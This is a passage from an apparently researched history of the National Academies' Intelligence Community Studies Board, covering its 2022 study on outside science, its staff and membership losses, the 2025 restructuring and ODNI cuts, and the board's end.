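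The committee complained that the existing science director was more of a coordinator than a leader, but its proposal would not give the new officer control over the agencies' budgets or priorities. The officer would have higher rank, a staff and direct access to the Director. That might be enough if the only problem were that agencies did not know about one another's work, but the committee also blamed security rules and a lack of incentives for sharing, which are harder to overcome without control of money. The committee wanted the officer to create incentives and raised the possibility of a fund, but left the details to ODNI.

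**More contact with scientists.** Recommendations 4.1 to 4.3 are about people. The first is that agencies should encourage their technical staff to attend conferences, present their work and invite outsiders to give talks, and should support travel and leave. The committee described intelligence scientists who take little part in open meetings and wear name tags marked only "U.S. Government", from which everyone else can guess where they work. This account is based on the members' own experience rather than a survey, but many of them had the background to know.

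Recommendation 4.2 is to offer more temporary posts to researchers from universities, companies and venture capital firms. Some would be unclassified or at the Secret level, because a security clearance typically took 18 months or more and the highest clearances subject the holder's publications to lifelong review.

Under recommendation 4.3, the agencies would copy some of the Defense Department's methods for getting to know academics. One model was the Defense Science Study Group, which had introduced more than 200 young scientists and engineers to national security problems over 35 years. Another was the military's grants for early-career researchers. The committee wanted grants to last three to five years, to match the time graduate students and postdoctoral researchers spend on a project. It also suggested a network of academics who would get clearances and spend perhaps two years embedded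 in an agency, according to the National Academies' chapter on domestic science.

The obvious objection is security, and the committee acknowledged that members of foreign militaries had come to the United States to take knowledge home. It answered that research often doesn't have to be secret until it is close to use, so an agency can start in the open and bring promising results inside later. Some of the managers interviewed were not convinced, and worried about cleared and uncleared people working closely together on related projects. The committee's consensus was that missing the world's best researchers is sometimes the greater risk. This judgment is reasonable, but without classified information the committee had little way of measuring either risk.

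Chang and Marletta, who led the study, both sat on the board, and the study dealt with the kind of outside contact that the board existed to provide. None of the 11 recommendations in the National Academies' summary mentions the board or the Experts Group, though the two leaders could have used the study to promote the board. The closest recommendation is for a center outside the agencies, possibly at a nonprofit, to collect open information about science. The Academies might have been a candidate to run it.

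It is hard to tell how much the study changed. The CIA's new technology officer and its fellowships for outside experts both predate the report, so they cannot be credited to it. The committee inferred from its charge that ODNI already saw the need for better use of outside science and wanted options. If ODNI later appointed a technology officer, that would be weak evidence of the report's influence, because the think tank had made the same recommendation more than a year earlier.

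### Data storage in 2024

The board's 2024 publication, a rapid expert consultation sponsored by ODNI, was much smaller in scope. It covered archival storage, which is for data that an agency has to keep for a long time but seldom reads. According to the National Academies, the agencies' holdings had grown dramatically as sensors and means of communication multiplied. The subject suits a rapid consultation because an agency choosing a storage medium mostly needs to know how long it lasts, how much it holds and what it costs. Hoogs had raised a related problem at the 2017 workshop, where he predicted that the growth of video data would cancel out gains in computing speed.

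## Staff losses, reorganization and the end of the board, 2022 to 2026

The National Academies presented the study of outside science at a webinar on 14 December 2022, according to their *Leveraging the Future Research and Development Ecosystem for the Intelligence Community* page. By then the board had lost its director and several other staff. It closed within about three years, apparently without a public announcement.

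### A smaller staff

The front matter of the 2022 study lists 12 members of the board's staff and gives leaving dates for five of them. An administrative assistant left in November 2021. Alan Shaw, the director, and Melvin Eulau, a senior program officer, left in March 2022. Liza Hamilton, a program officer, left in April, and Joseph Czika, another senior program officer, in June. The National Academies gave no reasons, and some may have moved to other jobs there.

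Caryn Leslie, a senior program officer, became acting director, with only one senior program officer, Anthony Fainberg, remaining to help her. Leslie had come to the Academies after retiring from the CIA, where she began as a scientific and technical intelligence analyst and moved into management, according to a biography the National Academies published for an earlier event with ODNI. Before joining the CIA, she had worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Air and Space Intelligence Center.

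In January 2026 the board's web page listed only one staff member, Leslie. The National Academies listed four staff for the Air Force Studies Board that April, but that board was still active. A finished project may need only a contact person, so the January page is poor evidence of how many people worked for the Intelligence Community Studies Board in its last year.

### The last members

Membership also fell, from 20 people in the 2022 front matter to 14 on the board's last roster. The roster is undated, but it must be later than the front matter because it lists Dean Cheng, a China specialist, as retired from the Heritage Foundation, where the earlier list still placed him. It may not be much later, because it includes Mark Lowenthal as a co-chair. He was already a member in August 2017, so under the limit of two three-year terms he should have left by August 2023 unless the Academies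 made an exception. The board's page in January 2026 also showed two co-chairs and 12 other members, which suggests that the Academies made few or no appointments in the meantime.

Thirteen members left and seven stayed: Lowenthal and his co-chair Michael Marletta, Cheng, Huban Gowadia of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, former Food and Drug Administration commissioner Margaret Hamburg, Carmen Middleton, and Arthur Money, a former assistant secretary of defense. Term limits probably explain some of the departures, since Frederick Chang, Anita Jones, David Relman and Elizabeth Rindskopf Parker had all joined by 2017. According to the National Academies, Chang had already stepped down as co-chair by the time the study came out.

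The seven newcomers brought a wide range of expertise, judging by the biographies that the National Academies published with the roster:

| New member | Background |
|---|---|
| Jesse Bloom | Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center; studies how influenza and the COVID-19 virus evolve |
| Hans Davies | Futurist at Toffler Associates; facilitator for the 2022 encryption study |
| Michael Groen | Retired Marine Corps lieutenant general; former director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
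| Steven Lipner | Software security specialist; led Microsoft's secure development team |
| Laura McNamara | Anthropologist at Sandia National Laboratories; studies how people work with computer tools in high-stakes decisions |
| Michelle Rozo | Molecular biologist at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for national security |
| Angela Stent | Georgetown University; former national intelligence officer for Russia and Eurasia |

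Groen had been the senior executive for artificial intelligence in the Department of Defense and, earlier, the deputy chief of computer network operations at the National Security Agency. He had managed AI and knew what it takes to get a large organization to use it, but neither he nor anyone else on the roster was an AI researcher, which is surprising for a board that had run two workshops on machine learning.

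McNamara may have been the most useful addition, because the board's projects had mostly neglected her subject. Stent's knowledge of Russia complemented Cheng's knowledge of China.

The share of board members elected to one of the three academies also fell, from at least nine of 20 in 2022 to four of the final 14. Lipner was the only newcomer among the four.

### The Experts Group goes on hiatus

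The Experts Group, the board's pool of volunteer advisers, shrank by more than half. The undated flyer that claims more than 500 volunteers also says that the board organized the group, and it lists a separate email address for the group. By June 2026, according to the National Academies, the group's web page claimed only "more than 200 experts", did not mention the board, and directed questions to the general address of the Division on Engineering and Physical Sciences. That division had already been reorganized by then, so the page's text was probably some years old, and the drop in numbers may have happened well before 2026.

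It's also unclear whether the pool shrank because volunteers lost interest or because the staff removed people who never replied. But a pool of 200 is less likely than a larger one to include the right specialist for an agency with an unusual question.

By October 2026 the National Academies had added a notice to the page that the group was "currently on hiatus". Inquiries now went to Michelle Schwalbe, who leads the part of the Academies that took over the board's field. The Academies still labeled the group "In progress", so these labels are only a rough guide to whether a group is active. The notice must have gone up between June and October, at least five months after the website first showed the board as completed. The service may have stopped earlier.

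### The 2025 restructuring

The Academies were in financial trouble before the second Trump administration began canceling contracts. *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (Wadman, 2025) reported deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023. Shaw and his colleagues left in 2022, but no source connects their departure to that year's deficit. By June 2025 the National Research Council had laid off more than 50 employees, and total layoffs could have reached 250.

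On 16 June 2025 the Academies announced that most of the work of five program divisions would move into two centers, one for health, people and places and the other for science and technology, each with six program areas. The Transportation Research Board and the Gulf Research Program would stay largely as they were. Leaders told staff that the change was necessary for reasons including financial sustainability and efficiency, and expected to have the new structure in place that fall (National Academies, 2025). The announcement described a yearlong strategic analysis, so planning must have started in 2024, but it also cited "rapidly changing federal policies and budgets".

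A month later the Academies chose Tina Bahadori to run the new Center for Advancing Science and Technology, according to *National Academies Appoint Three Executive Directors for New Centers and International Office* (Korsen, 2025). Bahadori was the executive director of the Division on Engineering and Physical Sciences, the board's parent, so a leader's unfamiliarity with the division does not explain why the board lost its place. Her new center also kept the board's subject.

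Mervis (2025), in *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm*, reported that the reorganization might eliminate up to a fifth of the National Research Council's advisory boards. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reported that the council had since lost more than 50 federal contracts, a figure from *Science*, and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of the Academy, told Zhang that cancellations on this scale were "unprecedented".

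The council's spending on its own work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14 percent from 2024 to 2025. An Academies spokesperson pointed out to Zhang that one year's spending can come from awards made in earlier years, so the drop does not measure the canceled contracts. Over the same period, spending from National Science Foundation funds fell by 27 percent and from NASA funds by 20 percent, while spending from Department of Energy funds rose by 10 percent. Zhang gives no figure for ODNI, and none of these accounts says whether the board's contract was among those lost.

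### When the board ended

The board's last dated sign of activity is the 2024 paper on data storage. The National Academies' web page for the board read "Recently completed" in January and March 2026, and "Completed" in late July and August. The board therefore ended between the 2024 paper and January 2026. No end date for its contract has been found, nor any notice that ODNI canceled it.

The change of label might help date the board's end if the website automatically drops the word "recently" after a fixed interval. If that interval is six months, the board would have ended between September 2025 and January 2026, during or soon after the restructuring. If it is a year, the board would have ended between March and July 2025, possibly before the Academies had announced anything. But these intervals are guesses, and an employee may have edited the page by hand.

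The National Academies' *Physical Sciences, Systems, and Infrastructure Program Area* page for March 2026 lists the Intelligence Community Studies Board as recently completed, along with the boards on materials and manufacturing and on energy. It lists the mathematics board as still in progress.

The Air Force Studies Board was in progress in April 2026, and its page still named the Department of the Air Force as sponsor. The Navy's board dated from 1974, but the National Academies' *Naval Studies Board* page was marked "Recently completed" in August 2026, as was the *Board on Army Research and Development (BOARD)* page in July. If the labels do follow a timetable, the intelligence board ended before the Navy and Army boards.

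This pattern would be explained if the Academies cut boards generally, or if individual sponsors decided to stop paying. The Air Force board kept its sponsor and survived, which is some evidence for the second explanation. But it is only one case, and the Academies might have wanted to keep their Air Force work for other reasons.

### ODNI's own cuts

ODNI was shrinking in the same period. On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced ODNI 2.0, a plan to cut the office by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year (ODNI, 2025). CBS News reported that the office had about 2,000 employees in February and 1,500 in mid-August, and planned to shrink to about 1,300. Going from 2,000 to 1,300 would be a cut of 35 percent, a little less than ODNI announced.

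Two parts of the plan could have affected the board. Gabbard was coordinating an effort across all 18 intelligence organizations to eliminate "wasteful contracts and duplicative staff", and the proposed reductions came to about $1.3 billion a year. She also told IARPA to look for solutions to near-term problems instead of investing in long-term concepts that might never be relevant. The board, whose encryption study looked up to 20 years ahead, would not have been an obvious priority under that approach.

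ODNI's *Fact Sheet* announces the end of the External Research Council, an advisory group created only in late 2024, and of the Strategic Futures Group, which made long-range forecasts. Despite its name, the External Research Council was separate from the Academies' board. Neither the fact sheet nor the press release mentions the board or the Academies. ODNI may have let the board's contract lapse as part of these cuts, but it may equally have done so months earlier, or the Academies may have closed the board themselves.

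The administration was also closing outside science panels elsewhere. The Department of Health and Human Services disbanded 77 advisory committees in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, after ending only two in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. Those were government committees, which an agency can abolish directly. The intelligence board belonged to the Academies, so ODNI could stop funding it but not dissolve it.

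In 2026 President Trump and other Republicans proposed ending all federal funding for the Academies, alleging conflicts of interest on some of their climate panels. These proposals came too late to have caused the board's end. Zhang, writing in August, placed them in "recent months", and by then the website had shown the board as completed for at least half a year.

### No direct successor

The Academies kept intelligence among their subjects. In November 2026, the page for the program area that Schwalbe leads still listed "defense and intelligence" among the fields it covers, but the page named no intelligence board.

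The nearest thing to a replacement for the board is a National Academies committee that works for the Pentagon. The *Horizon Scanning and Emerging Technology for Department of War Standing Committee* page describes a group that follows research around the world to help the department avoid technological surprise. It plans quarterly unclassified events and may add classified meetings. Its members can also advise officials informally, individually or in small groups, which is a little like what the Experts Group did for the intelligence agencies.

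Some of the new committee's members and staff had earlier ties to the Academies' intelligence work. Nia Johnson, who is on the staff, was a program officer for the intelligence board in 2022. David Honey, one of the committee's two co-chairs, ran ODNI's science and technology office when it helped set up the 2014 study of bulk collection. According to his biography, he sponsored several Academies activities while he was there. Lisa Porter, a committee member, was the founding director of IARPA. She and another member, Laura Haas, served on the committee for the 2022 study of outside science, though Porter resigned before it finished.

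None of the new committee's 15 members was on the intelligence board's last roster of 14. The National Academies do not call the committee a successor to the board, and its sponsor is the Department of War rather than ODNI. Its statement of task includes no duty to the intelligence agencies as a group and no responsibility for the Experts Group. An agency such as the CIA might benefit from the unclassified events, but taking the agency's questions is not part of the committee's task.
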